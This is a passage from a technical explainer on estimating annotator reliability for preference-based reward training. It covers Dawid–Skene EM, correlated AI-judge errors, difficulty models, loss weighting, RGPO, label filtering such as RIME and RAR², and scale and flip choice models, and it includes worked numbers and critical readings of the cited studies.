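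Bonald and Combes also proved a lower bound on the number of items that any method needs. In the hardest cases, halving the colleagues' $2a-1$ raises the number needed at least sixteenfold. If each annotator labels half of the items instead of all of them, the number needed quadruples, because any two annotators then share only a quarter of the items.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced a model that uses all the annotators' labels at once and allows for different kinds of error. In their data, anaesthetists rated 45 patients' health on a four-point scale before surgery, and nobody knew the patients' true categories. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) reanalyze these data in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*.

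The model gives each annotator $k$ a confusion matrix. Its entry $M^{(k)}_{cl}$ is the probability that the annotator reports label $l$ when the true label is $c$. Someone who leans toward the first response might have this matrix:

| | Reports "first" | Reports "second" |
|---|---|---|
| First is better | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Second is better | 0.35 | 0.65 |

This person's average accuracy is 0.80, but a vote for the second response is stronger evidence than a vote for the first. A vote for the second response favors it by 13 to 1 (0.65 against 0.05), while a vote for the first favors it by only 2.7 to 1. If the two rows were identical, the votes would carry no information. An annotator who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, provided the model's estimates reflect the inversion.

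With the true labels in hand, a company could fill in the matrices by counting. With the matrices in hand, it could calculate the probable labels. Expectation–maximization (EM) is an algorithm that starts with a guess about the labels and alternates between the two calculations. Write $p_i(c)$ for the current probability that item $i$'s true label is $c$. The usual starting guess is the share of votes, so an item with votes A, A and B begins with a probability of 2/3 for A. EM then repeats two updates:

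1. **Update the annotators.** Count each annotator's labels, weighting each item by the probability of its possible true labels. Averaging $p_i(c)$ over all items also gives $q_c$, the share of items whose true label is $c$.

$$M^{(k)}_{cl} = \frac{\sum_i p_i(c)\,\mathbf{1}[z_{ki}=l]}{\sum_i p_i(c)}, \qquad q_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(c)$$

2. **Update the labels.** Apply Bayes' rule to each item's votes, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

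$$p_i(c) \propto q_c \prod_k M^{(k)}_{c,\,z_{ki}}$$

The sums in the matrix formula run over the items that annotator $k$ labeled, and the product runs over the annotators who labeled item $i$. EM stops when the estimates no longer change.

For example, an annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 might vote A while two annotators with accuracies of 0.6 vote B. The probability of these votes is $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$ if A is correct and $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$ if B is correct. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, the probability of A is $0.144/0.180 = 0.8$, so the one good annotator outweighs the two weak ones. In the next update of the annotators' accuracies, this comparison counts as 0.8 of a correct answer for the first annotator and 0.2 for each of the other two.

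The same calculation can be written as a weighted vote in which each annotator has a weight of $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, and Bonald and Combes prove that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions. The weight is 2.20 at an accuracy of 0.9 and 0.41 at 0.6, so it takes six of the weaker annotators to outvote one of the stronger ones. Unequal prior odds can also shift the result. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two of three annotators choose a category, but the probability that it is correct is only 0.11, partly because a fifth of items belong to it. With even prior odds, the probability would be 0.34.

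Dawid and Skene's abstract describes EM as "slow but sure". Joglekar and colleagues are less confident, because EM can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Pullin and colleagues add that it often estimates entries of the matrix as exactly 0 or 1. If an entry is 0, a single vote can rule out an answer regardless of how everyone else voted. To prevent this, they use a prior that by default has about the same effect on each row of the matrix as eight earlier ratings with 60% accuracy.

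Rating scales need more data than comparisons because a confusion matrix for a five-point scale has 20 free entries per annotator, while one for comparisons has two. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, treats the points on the scale as ordered and gives each AI judge one reliability number and a set of thresholds, for a total of five numbers on a five-point scale. Ahn proves that Dawid–Skene needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy, even when the assumptions of both models hold.

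EM gives each comparison a probability as well as a most likely label, and the probability is worth keeping. In simulations in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024), classifiers trained on the probabilities had much smaller errors than classifiers trained on the most likely labels. Some later methods run EM together with reward training.

### What the method needs

Measuring agreement requires annotators to label some of the same items, so a dataset with one label per comparison is not enough. With only two annotators, the agreement rate determines the product of $2a_1-1$ and $2a_2-1$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies, but not the separate values. At least three annotators are therefore needed, and each must share items with the other two. Once a company has estimated the accuracies of three annotators, it can estimate a newcomer's from items shared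 with just one of them. For example, if Ana's accuracy is 0.9 and a newcomer agrees with her 58% of the time, then the newcomer's $2a-1 = 0.16/0.8 = 0.2$, which gives an accuracy of 0.6.

The annotators must also be better than chance on the whole. Accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 produce the same agreement rates as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so we cannot tell from agreement rates alone whether everyone is usually right or usually wrong. Han and colleagues exclude the second solution by requiring every annotator to do better than random. That suits a crowd containing random clickers but not one in which a few people consistently invert their answers. Bonald and Combes allow for a few such people by requiring only that the average of $2a-1$ be positive. Researchers can check this assumption with a few gold questions. If two teams share no items, it has to hold within each team.

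Dawid–Skene assumes that each comparison has one right answer, so it treats a minority's genuine preference as error. It also assumes that annotators' errors are independent given that answer, which is the assumption most likely to fail.

### When annotators share a mistake

Suppose Dan and Eve always choose the longer response, which is better in 60% of comparisons. Fay reads carefully and is right 90% of the time, whatever the length. Dan and Eve always agree with each other, and each agrees with Fay on 58% of comparisons. The three-way formula estimates an accuracy of 1.00 for Dan and Eve and 0.58 for Fay, when the true values are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.90. All three are better than chance, so the error comes entirely from the bias that Dan and Eve share.

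A fourth annotator can reveal the problem. Gus is as careful as Fay, and their errors are independent. Fay's estimated accuracy is 0.58 when calculated from Dan and Eve, but 0.90 when calculated from Dan and Gus. If all errors were independent, every pair of other annotators should give the same estimate apart from sampling error, so a gap this wide suggests that some errors are correlated. The check fails if all four annotators share the bias.

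Another check is to relabel the choices according to a suspected bias. Kappa between Dan and Fay is 0.16 when the labels are "first" and "second", but 0 when they are "longer" and "shorter", because Dan then gives the same label every time. The check works only for biases the company thinks to look for.

AI judges share many mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral toward another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of independent votes that $J$ judges are worth is:

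$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\bar\phi}$$

The correlation between judges was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of these errors may reflect questions on which people disagree, but even on questions where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Human labels weren't fully independent either. Kohli estimates that ten of them were equivalent to about six independent votes on these questions.

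Dawid–Skene did not improve on a plain majority vote. It matched the reference answer on 70.7% of questions, compared with 72.0% for majority vote. On response comparisons from RewardBench, both methods scored 92.7%, while the best single judge scored 95.5%. Identifying that judge requires gold questions, several hundred of them if the candidates are close. The exact figures are dated because newer models have since overtaken panel members such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

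Another approach is to model the dependence between judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges in which a method that knows each judge's accuracy but assumes independence chooses the wrong label with near certainty. The paper's model adds a term for each pair of judges that tend to vote together. If judges depend on one another in the same way whichever label is right, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but it gives redundant judges less weight.

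This model did better than the classical methods on three tasks: judging relevance, toxicity and summaries. Kohli tested a simpler correction for correlation, with less encouraging results. The correction closed about a fifth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges on RewardBench, but did worse than majority vote on another dataset, even though it used gold labels to set the weights.

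### Allowing for item difficulty

Annotators can make errors on the same items without sharing a bias, because some comparisons are hard for everyone. Suppose three annotators are always right on the easy half of the items and flip coins on the hard half. Their true accuracy is 0.75. Each pair agrees on 75% of items, from which the three-way formula gives an estimated accuracy of 0.85. Difficulty can also make scores unfair, since an annotator who receives harder items than colleagues will look less able.

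Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, address this with a model called GLAD, which gives each annotator a skill $s_k$ and each item an ease $u_i$, where $u_i$ is always positive:

$$P(z_{ki} = T_i) = \sigma(s_k u_i)$$

An annotator with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 1, and 55% of the time if the ease is 0.1. A skill of zero means guessing, and a negative skill means the annotator tends to invert the answers. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same function $\sigma$, and there a larger difference in reward makes a comparison easier. EM estimates skill, ease and the true labels together, and the company can fix the labels of any gold questions in advance. In one simulation, 50 random starting points led to almost identical accuracy, so local optima were not a serious problem there.

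Another simulation had 50 annotators and 1,000 images, half of which were hard to label. GLAD got 4.5% of labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for majority vote. The paper reports a ratio of 25 good annotators to 1 bad one, but majority vote would then have made almost no errors. The ratio was probably reversed, in which case the simulation tested how well each method could find a couple of experts among mostly weak annotators.

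The evidence from real labels is more limited. Twenty crowdworkers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment, and two certified experts supplied the reference answers. GLAD matched the experts on 78.12% of the photographs, and majority vote matched them on 71.88%, a difference of ten photographs. Answering "no" every time would have matched them on 64%.

Han and colleagues tested whether a model must include item difficulty to explain real data. Five dentists each examined about 4,000 X-rays for early tooth decay. The researchers fitted several models, used each to simulate new ratings, and compared the simulated number of positive votes per X-ray with the real number. Dawid–Skene predicted too many split votes and failed the test, whereas three models with item difficulty passed. On a set of crowdsourced language judgments, models with difficulty matched the observed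 votes more closely, but no model fitted them well. A company can run the same check on its own annotators before trusting their scores.

Difficulty adds at least one unknown for every item, and two or three labels per comparison provide little information about it. Difficulty also doesn't explain most of the errors that AI judges share. Kohli grouped questions by difficulty, measured by how much the 100 people disagreed. Differences between the groups accounted for only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall from independent voting with three groups, and 13.5% with ten.

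## Filtering annotations and weighting the training loss

Once a company has a reliability score for each annotator, it can drop the comparisons made by annotators who score below a threshold, or keep those comparisons and give them less weight in the training loss. Neither method changes the Bradley–Terry model, so both take only a few lines of code and work with DPO as well as with a separate reward model.

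### The weighted loss

If comparison $i$ has loss weight $w_i$, the loss becomes:

$$\mathcal{L}_w = -\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log\sigma(\Delta_i)$$

Its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_w = -\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta_i)\bigr)\,\nabla\Delta_i$$

Dividing by the sum of the weights, instead of by $N$, stops a low average weight from acting like a lower learning rate. The factor $1-\sigma(\Delta_i)$ in the gradient is the same as in the standard loss, so at equal weight, labels that contradict the model still have the largest effect. A label with a weight of 0.2 that contradicts the model by a margin of 2 has a weighted factor of 0.18, compared with 0.12 for a full-weight label that agrees with the model by the same margin.

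Filtering is the special case of weighting in which every weight is 0 or 1. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* lists this binary rule alongside weights that rise with an annotator's consistency, either linearly or along an S-shaped curve.

Take the earlier example in which a good and a bad annotator each supply half the comparisons of a pair with a true margin of 2. The fitted margin depends on the weight of the bad annotator:

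| Weight of the bad annotator | Bad annotator clicks at random | Bad annotator picks the worse, longer response 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.14 |
| 0.2 | 1.50 | 1.06 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the last column, a weight of 0.2 is enough to rank the better response first again, but the margin is only about half of what it should be.

### What weighting costs in data

Down-weighting comparisons makes the fitted rewards depend on fewer labels, which increases random error. The effective sample size measures this cost:

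$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted comparisons whose average would be as precise as the weighted average. With 700 comparisons at a weight of 1 and 300 at 0.2, the weights add up to 760 and their squares to 712, so the effective sample size is $760^2/712$, or about 811. Filtering out the 300 would reduce it to 700.

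This formula assumes that all the labels are equally noisy, in which case there would be no reason to weight them. A small extension takes accuracy into account. Suppose each annotator's report matches what an error-free annotator would have chosen with probability $a_i$ and is the opposite otherwise. For two responses of nearly equal quality, the weighted data are then worth this many error-free comparisons:

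$$n_{\text{info}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i(2a_i-1)\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The weights that maximize this quantity are proportional to $2a_i-1$, so an annotator with an accuracy of 0.6 should get a quarter of the weight of one with an accuracy of 0.9. The table applies the formula to the same 1,000 comparisons, of which 700 come from annotators with an accuracy of 0.9 and 300 from annotators whose accuracy is either 0.6 or 0.8.

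| Weight of the 300 | Worth if their accuracy is 0.6 | Worth if their accuracy is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 548 |
| 0.2 | 460 | 499 |
| 0 | 448 | 448 |

If the 300 are poor, dropping them is almost as good as giving them a small weight, and either is clearly better than weighting everyone equally. But if a short test has underrated them and their accuracy is 0.8, filtering loses 18% of the data's value, while a weight of 0.2 loses 9%. The main advantage of a small weight over filtering is therefore that it protects against errors in the reliability scores.

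Using accuracy itself as the weight counts weak annotators' labels too heavily. The 0.6 group would get two-thirds of the weight of the 0.9 group, and the data would then be equivalent to 432 error-free comparisons, fewer than if the company had dropped the 0.6 group altogether.

The overall percentage of data kept can also hide gaps in topic coverage. If the 300 removed comparisons include every question about tax, the reward model has no tax questions to train on, even though 70% of the data remains.

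### When a weight changes nothing

Suppose one annotator supplies all the labels and gets a weight of 0.2. Every term in the loss then has the same factor, which cancels when we divide by the sum of the weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_w = -\frac{1}{Nw}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w\log\sigma(\Delta_i) = \mathcal{L}$$

If all the labels come from one annotator, giving them a constant weight does not change the fitted reward. Suppose the annotator accidentally reverses 20% of their choices. A response with a true margin of 2 then wins 73% of the time instead of 88%, and the fitted margin is 0.99 whether the weight is 1, 0.2 or 0.01. Recovering the true margin would require a choice model that accounts for the 20% error rate.

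Dividing by $N$ instead would not solve the problem. The minimum of the loss would stay where it was unless training also penalized large rewards. In that case, the penalty would count for more relative to the labels and shrink the rewards further.

The same thing happens within a dataset when a single annotator handles a whole subject, to the extent that the reward model learns that subject separately from the others. Weights determine whose judgments count more when annotators disagree, either on the same comparison or on similar ones. They do not correct anyone's errors. They are most useful when several people judge each comparison, but Huang and colleagues point out that very few public preference datasets include multiple judgments per comparison.

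### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

Huang and colleagues used two such datasets to test Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. RGPO combines filtering and weighting. It first fits the Dawid–Skene model to votes for response A, response B or a tie. Each annotator's reliability score $q_k$ is the average of the three diagonal entries of their confusion matrix, so someone who guesses among the three options would score about 0.33. RGPO then takes the most probable label for each comparison and drops the comparison if that label is a tie.

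The remaining comparisons get a weight based on how far the annotators agreed. RGPO ignores tie votes at this stage and calculates the share of reliability behind each response. If $P$ is the share behind response A, the consistency weight is 1 minus the entropy of the vote:

$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

This is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. RGPO rescales it before multiplying the DPO loss:

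$$\tilde{s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\left(\frac{s}{\lambda}\right)+1\right)$$

The constant $\lambda$ is 1 by default. For four annotators with reliability scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the formulas give:

| Vote | $s$ | Loss weight $\tilde{s}$ |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| The least reliable annotator dissents | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| The most reliable annotator dissents | 0.11 | 0.55 |
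| Reliability is evenly split | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Because $s$ is never negative, the loss weight never falls below one half. An evenly split comparison still has 57% of the influence of a unanimous one, and weights in this range can reduce the effective sample size by at most 8%. According to an appendix, the researchers normalized the output to the range from 0 to 1. If that involved a further rescaling, the printed formula does not include it.

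The weight also measures agreement more than reliability. RGPO divides each score by the total for that comparison, so four poor annotators who agree produce the same weight of 0.88 as four excellent ones. In one of the paper's examples, four annotators all preferred the same explanation of a Sierpinski triangle, a geometric pattern, while four others split evenly over how to keep food warm. Such weighting shifts training toward questions with checkable answers.

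### What RGPO's results depend on

MultiPref, one of the two datasets, has 10,461 comparisons by 227 identified annotators. Their average reliability score was 0.646, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. Most of those who scored below 0.4 had labeled very few comparisons, so their low scores reflect a lack of data at least as much as poor judgment.

The other dataset, 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2, doesn't record who gave each rating, so the researchers treated the ratings in each of six positions in the data as the work of a separate annotator. The resulting scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, and some positions had consistently higher ratings or wider gaps between responses. These differences may carry useful information, but each position can mix ratings from many people, so the scores are not ARMs for individual annotators.

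The researchers trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. They measured how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's responses to those of an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 makes this comparison on 805 everyday instructions and corrects for response length, while Arena-Hard uses 500 more difficult instructions. The table shows win rates in percent without and with RGPO.

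| Dataset and method | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
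| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

RGPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score in all twelve cases, with a median gain of 2.4 points, so its benefit is probably real on these datasets. The largest gains are less impressive than they look because SimPO on HelpSteer2 badly degraded both models, and RGPO made up only part of the loss on Arena-Hard, where Llama had scored 36.9 before any of this training. Qwen had started at 49.1 on AlpacaEval 2, and every version of it trained on HelpSteer2 scored lower, with or without RGPO.

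An ablation, in which the researchers removed one part of the method at a time, suggests that the loss weights contributed the smaller share of the gain. These figures are for Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref:

| Version | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Consistency weights, no reliability estimation | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Dawid–Skene labels, no weights | 37.5 | 45.4 |
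| Full RGPO | 38.3 | 46.6 |

The new labels alone produced 70% of the AlpacaEval 2 gain and 59% of the Arena-Hard gain. Much of their effect may come from filtering. Dawid–Skene classified 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when every vote counted equally, so RGPO trained on 19% fewer comparisons than plain DPO. The smaller dataset also accounts for nearly all of the reduction of about 19% in training time, which the paper presents as a gain in efficiency.

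To check whether RGPO was just removing doubtful cases, the researchers dropped labels that annotators had marked as guesses or not confident. This gave 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 45.2 on Arena-Hard, better than plain DPO but worse than RGPO. However, it removed only 4% of the individual votes. A fairer test would drop as many comparisons as RGPO does, starting with those with the closest votes.

The tests of different weight formulas also give little support to strong weighting. Using $s$ directly as the weight, which gives an evenly split comparison zero weight, scored 35.5 on AlpacaEval 2, no better than plain DPO. The best score for any value of $\lambda$ was 39.1, at $\lambda = 3$, where the weights are nearly equal, ranging from 0.50 to 0.66. The weights at $\lambda = 2.5$ are almost the same as at $\lambda = 3$, yet the score was 36.4. That 2.7-point gap is about as large as RGPO's whole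 gain over DPO in this setup. The paper lists a single random seed, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Filtering out annotators can change the standard the labels reflect as well as the amount of noise in them. The clearest evidence is the 18.6% flip rate for PluriHarms labels in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. They chose borderline prompts, aiming to take 64% from the three middle levels of an eleven-level harm scale.

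Filtering at the median inconsistency score removed half of the annotators. The researchers then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, with 50 as the cutoff. Compared with drawing from everyone, the label flipped for 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half and for 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. These counts sum to 28, or 18.7% of the 150 prompts, so the headline figure appears to combine them. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators changed 11.3% of labels. Even that may overstate the effect of inconsistency, because drawing from a random half of the annotators would also flip some borderline prompts.

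The direction of the change is more informative than the number of flips. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, so a reward model trained on their labels would probably be stricter. This is an improvement only if the stricter standard is the intended one. Li and colleagues treat disagreement in the dataset as information about people's values. They found, for example, that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to rate prompts as more harmful, although personal traits on their own explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings. The filter removes many of the more lenient judgments, but it does not remove an obvious demographic group, since such traits also barely predict inconsistency.

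The inconsistency scores also varied smoothly across annotators instead of forming a good group and a bad one, so a threshold at the median separates annotators with nearly the same scores. For repeated ratings, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests calibrating the threshold on clear cases where any attentive person should agree. A company would measure how much people's repeated ratings differ on those items and treat differences more than 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average as inconsistent. The paper also recommends reviewing flagged annotators' work before excluding anyone.

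### Filtering individual labels

A company can also filter individual labels, which preserves an annotator's good work. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) reviews 13 ways of cleaning preference data and divides the task into identifying unreliable labels and deciding whether to drop or reverse them. The methods use AI judges, reward models or simple rules to find suspect labels.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) is an influential early example of filtering labels with the reward model itself. It trains simulated robots using comparisons between short clips of behavior. RIME computes the loss of each label under the current reward model, which is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ for an ordinary choice. It trains on labels whose loss is below a moving threshold and ignores most of the others. If the loss exceeds 6.9, meaning the model gives the recorded choice a probability of less than 0.001,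 RIME reverses the label before training on it.

RIME's filtering threshold is lenient early in training and then tightens, because a new reward model cannot yet reliably identify wrong labels. RIME also starts by training the reward model to predict how unfamiliar each situation is to the robot, which requires no human labels. Without these precautions, early filtering mistakes could reinforce themselves.

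Cheng and colleagues reversed between 10% and 30% of the labels at random and compared RIME with PEBBLE, the method it builds on. Averaged over the error rates, success at pressing a button rose from 50% to 86%, and success at hammering a nail from 26% to 42%. On a running task there was no gain. With 30% of labels reversed, the parts of the method contributed as follows on the button task:

| Version | Success rate |
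|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 22% |
| With the head start only | 26% |
| With the head start and filtering | 51% |
| With the head start, filtering and reversal | 80% |

A much simpler rule, which dropped up to 30% of the labels with the highest loss, reached 74% on the same task but only 38% on hammering, where RIME reached 59%. Even with filtering, RIME's success rate on the button task fell from 80% to 39% when it had half as many labels.

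These tests suit the method because random reversals have no pattern for a reward model to learn. But if most annotators prefer longer responses, the reward model will learn that preference. The labels with the highest loss will then include correct choices of shorter responses, and filtering would remove the evidence against the bias. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that simulated errors may differ from human ones. They ran a small test with five students who knew nothing about robotics. The students' 100 labels disagreed with an expert-designed reward almost 40% of the time, but the simulated robot still learned to do consecutive backflips.

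### Filtering the criteria that AI judges use

When an AI judge grades responses against a list of criteria, a developer can drop the criteria that the judge applies inconsistently. RAR², which Yin and colleagues published in November 2026, takes this approach. Its reward is a weighted sum of the judge's verdicts on the criteria. RAR² uses five verdicts on each of 16 responses to a prompt to estimate the probability that a criterion's $\rho_K$, the share of variation that reflects real differences between responses, is at least one half. If the probability is below 0.55, RAR² drops the criterion for all responses to that prompt and rescales the remaining weights.

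Some criteria, such as a required warning in a medical response, are too important to drop automatically. RAR² therefore always keeps criteria with large weights. It also keeps any criterion for which there is too little evidence.

Yin and colleagues tested RAR² on medical, financial, legal and other professional questions. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 33.7 with RAR² and 30.6 with all the criteria, while a 30-billion-parameter model averaged 47.5 and 43.9. Both methods used five verdicts per criterion, so the gain came from filtering, not from extra judging. Scores based on criteria could favor a model trained on criteria, so experts also compared responses from the two versions of the smaller model without knowing which was which. They preferred the RAR² version for 72 of 100 medical questions and the other version for 9. On finance and law, they preferred the RAR² version for 79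 questions and the other version for 18.

The benefit depended heavily on which criteria the method removed and how many. These are the smaller model's scores on HealthBench, the medical test:

| Criteria removed | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.2 |
| Threshold of 0.40 | 46.7 |
| Threshold of 0.55 | 49.7 |
| Threshold of 0.70 | 44.6 |
| Random criteria, as many as at 0.55 | 43.1 |

At a threshold of 0.40, RAR² removed less than 2% of the medical criteria and had little effect. At 0.70 it removed 26%, and the model did worse than with no filtering because useful criteria were removed along with noisy ones. The same pattern appeared on the other tests. A threshold copied from another project could therefore make a model worse than no filtering would, so developers should compare several values, including no filtering, on trusted data not used in training.

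## Putting reliability inside the choice model

Loss weights leave the Bradley–Terry model unchanged, so the model still treats all annotators as choosing the same way. A company can instead change the formula that converts a margin into a choice probability so that it accounts for each annotator's errors. Training then fits rewards to the choices with those errors taken into account, so it can find the right margins even if one error-prone person supplied every label.

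### The scale model and the flip model

The scale model multiplies the margin by a number for each annotator:

$$P(k \text{ chooses } y_w) = \sigma(\beta_k\Delta)$$

The scale parameter $\beta_k$, which is separate from DPO's constant $\beta$, measures how closely annotator $k$'s choices follow the reward. An annotator with $\beta_k = 0$ chooses at random, and one with a very large $\beta_k$ almost always picks the higher-scoring response. An annotator with a low positive $\beta_k$ often errs when two responses are close in quality but rarely when one is far better.

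In the flip model, the annotator forms a preference as the Bradley–Terry model describes, reports it with probability $\eta_k$, and reports the opposite otherwise:

$$P(k \text{ chooses } y_w) = \eta_k\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-\Delta) = (1-\eta_k) + (2\eta_k-1)\,\sigma(\Delta)$$

The second form shows that when $\eta_k$ is above one half, the probability always lies between $1-\eta_k$ and $\eta_k$. An annotator with $\eta_k = 0.8$ picks the worse response at least 20% of the time, even when the better one is obvious. The table gives the chance of choosing the better response.

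| Margin | Standard model | Scale model, $\beta_k = 0.5$ | Flip model, $\eta_k = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 56% | 57% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 79% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 98% | 80% |

The two unreliable annotators look the same at a margin of 2 but differ on easy pairs, so gold questions with obvious answers can show which model fits a given person. A low scale parameter is a poor explanation for someone who fails a fifth of those questions.

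Carelessness is often easier to picture as guessing. Suppose an annotator guesses at random with probability $g$ and otherwise chooses as the Bradley–Terry model describes. The choice probability is then $g/2 + (1-g)\,\sigma(\Delta)$, which is the flip model with $\eta_k = 1 - g/2$. Someone who guesses on 40% of comparisons therefore has an $\eta_k$ of 0.8.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the guessing version to train simulated robots and Atari players on people's comparisons of short video clips. It assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, equivalent to $\eta_k = 0.95$, because people make some errors at a constant rate even when one clip is far better. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that the 2017 paper did not explain the 10% figure, and fits the probability to data instead. *B-Pref*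 (2021), a benchmark for reward learning, combines the two models by simulating annotators with both a scale parameter and a flip probability.

In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) prefer the scale model for AI judges. They argue that AI judges rarely behave like hostile workers who invert their answers, but vary in how small a difference in quality they can detect. The argument is weaker for people, because the flip model also fits those who click at random without any hostility.

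### How hard a contradicted label pulls

The two models lead to very different training when a label contradicts the reward model. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin is $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ for the plain loss. For the other two it is:

$$\text{Scale: } \beta_k\bigl(1-\sigma(\beta_k\Delta)\bigr) \qquad\qquad \text{Flip: } \frac{(2\eta_k-1)\,\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)}{\eta_k\,\sigma(\Delta)+(1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(-\Delta)}$$

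Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 4 below the rejected one. With $\beta_k = 0.5$, the scale model's gradient is $0.5 \times \sigma(2)$, or 0.44. With $\eta_k = 0.8$, the flip model's gradient is $0.6 \times 0.0177 / 0.211$, or 0.05. The table compares these gradients with those from the plain loss and a constant loss weight.

| Margin | Plain loss | Weight of 0.5 | $\beta_k = 0.5$ | $\eta_k = 0.8$ |
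|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.05 |

In the first three losses, a stronger contradiction always produces a stronger pull, but in the flip model the pull peaks at one third near a margin of −0.7 and then fades toward zero.

Bayes' rule explains why accounting for annotator reliability shrinks the gradient when a label contradicts a confident prediction. At a margin of −4, the reward model gives a 1.8% probability that the annotator truly prefers the chosen response. A report from an annotator with $\eta_k = 0.8$ raises that probability to only 6.8%, so the label was probably flipped. The gradient is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.05. The plain loss treats the report as certain, which raises the probability to 100% and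 gives a gradient of 0.98.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, train language models with this loss, using a flip probability that varies between comparisons. They show that the loss's gradient is the ordinary DPO gradient multiplied by a factor that depends on the margin. For $\eta_k = 0.8$, the factor is 0.75 at a margin of 4, 0.60 at 0 and 0.05 at −4. The flip model therefore acts like a loss weight recalculated from the current margin at every training step. At a margin of 0, the gradient is proportional to $2\eta_k-1$, which matches the best constant weights for responses of nearly equal quality.

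Discounting labels that contradict the reward model is harmful when the model is wrong. Suppose the model has learned to overrate long responses, and it scores a short, correct answer A at 4 below a long, wrong answer B. Annotators who would truly prefer A 90% of the time, but report the opposite of their preference 20% of the time, choose A in 74% of comparisons. The average gradient on the score margin is 0.72 toward A with the plain loss and 0.034 toward A with the flip model. The flip model therefore starts correcting the margin about 21 times more slowly, and a short training run may end before the error is corrected.

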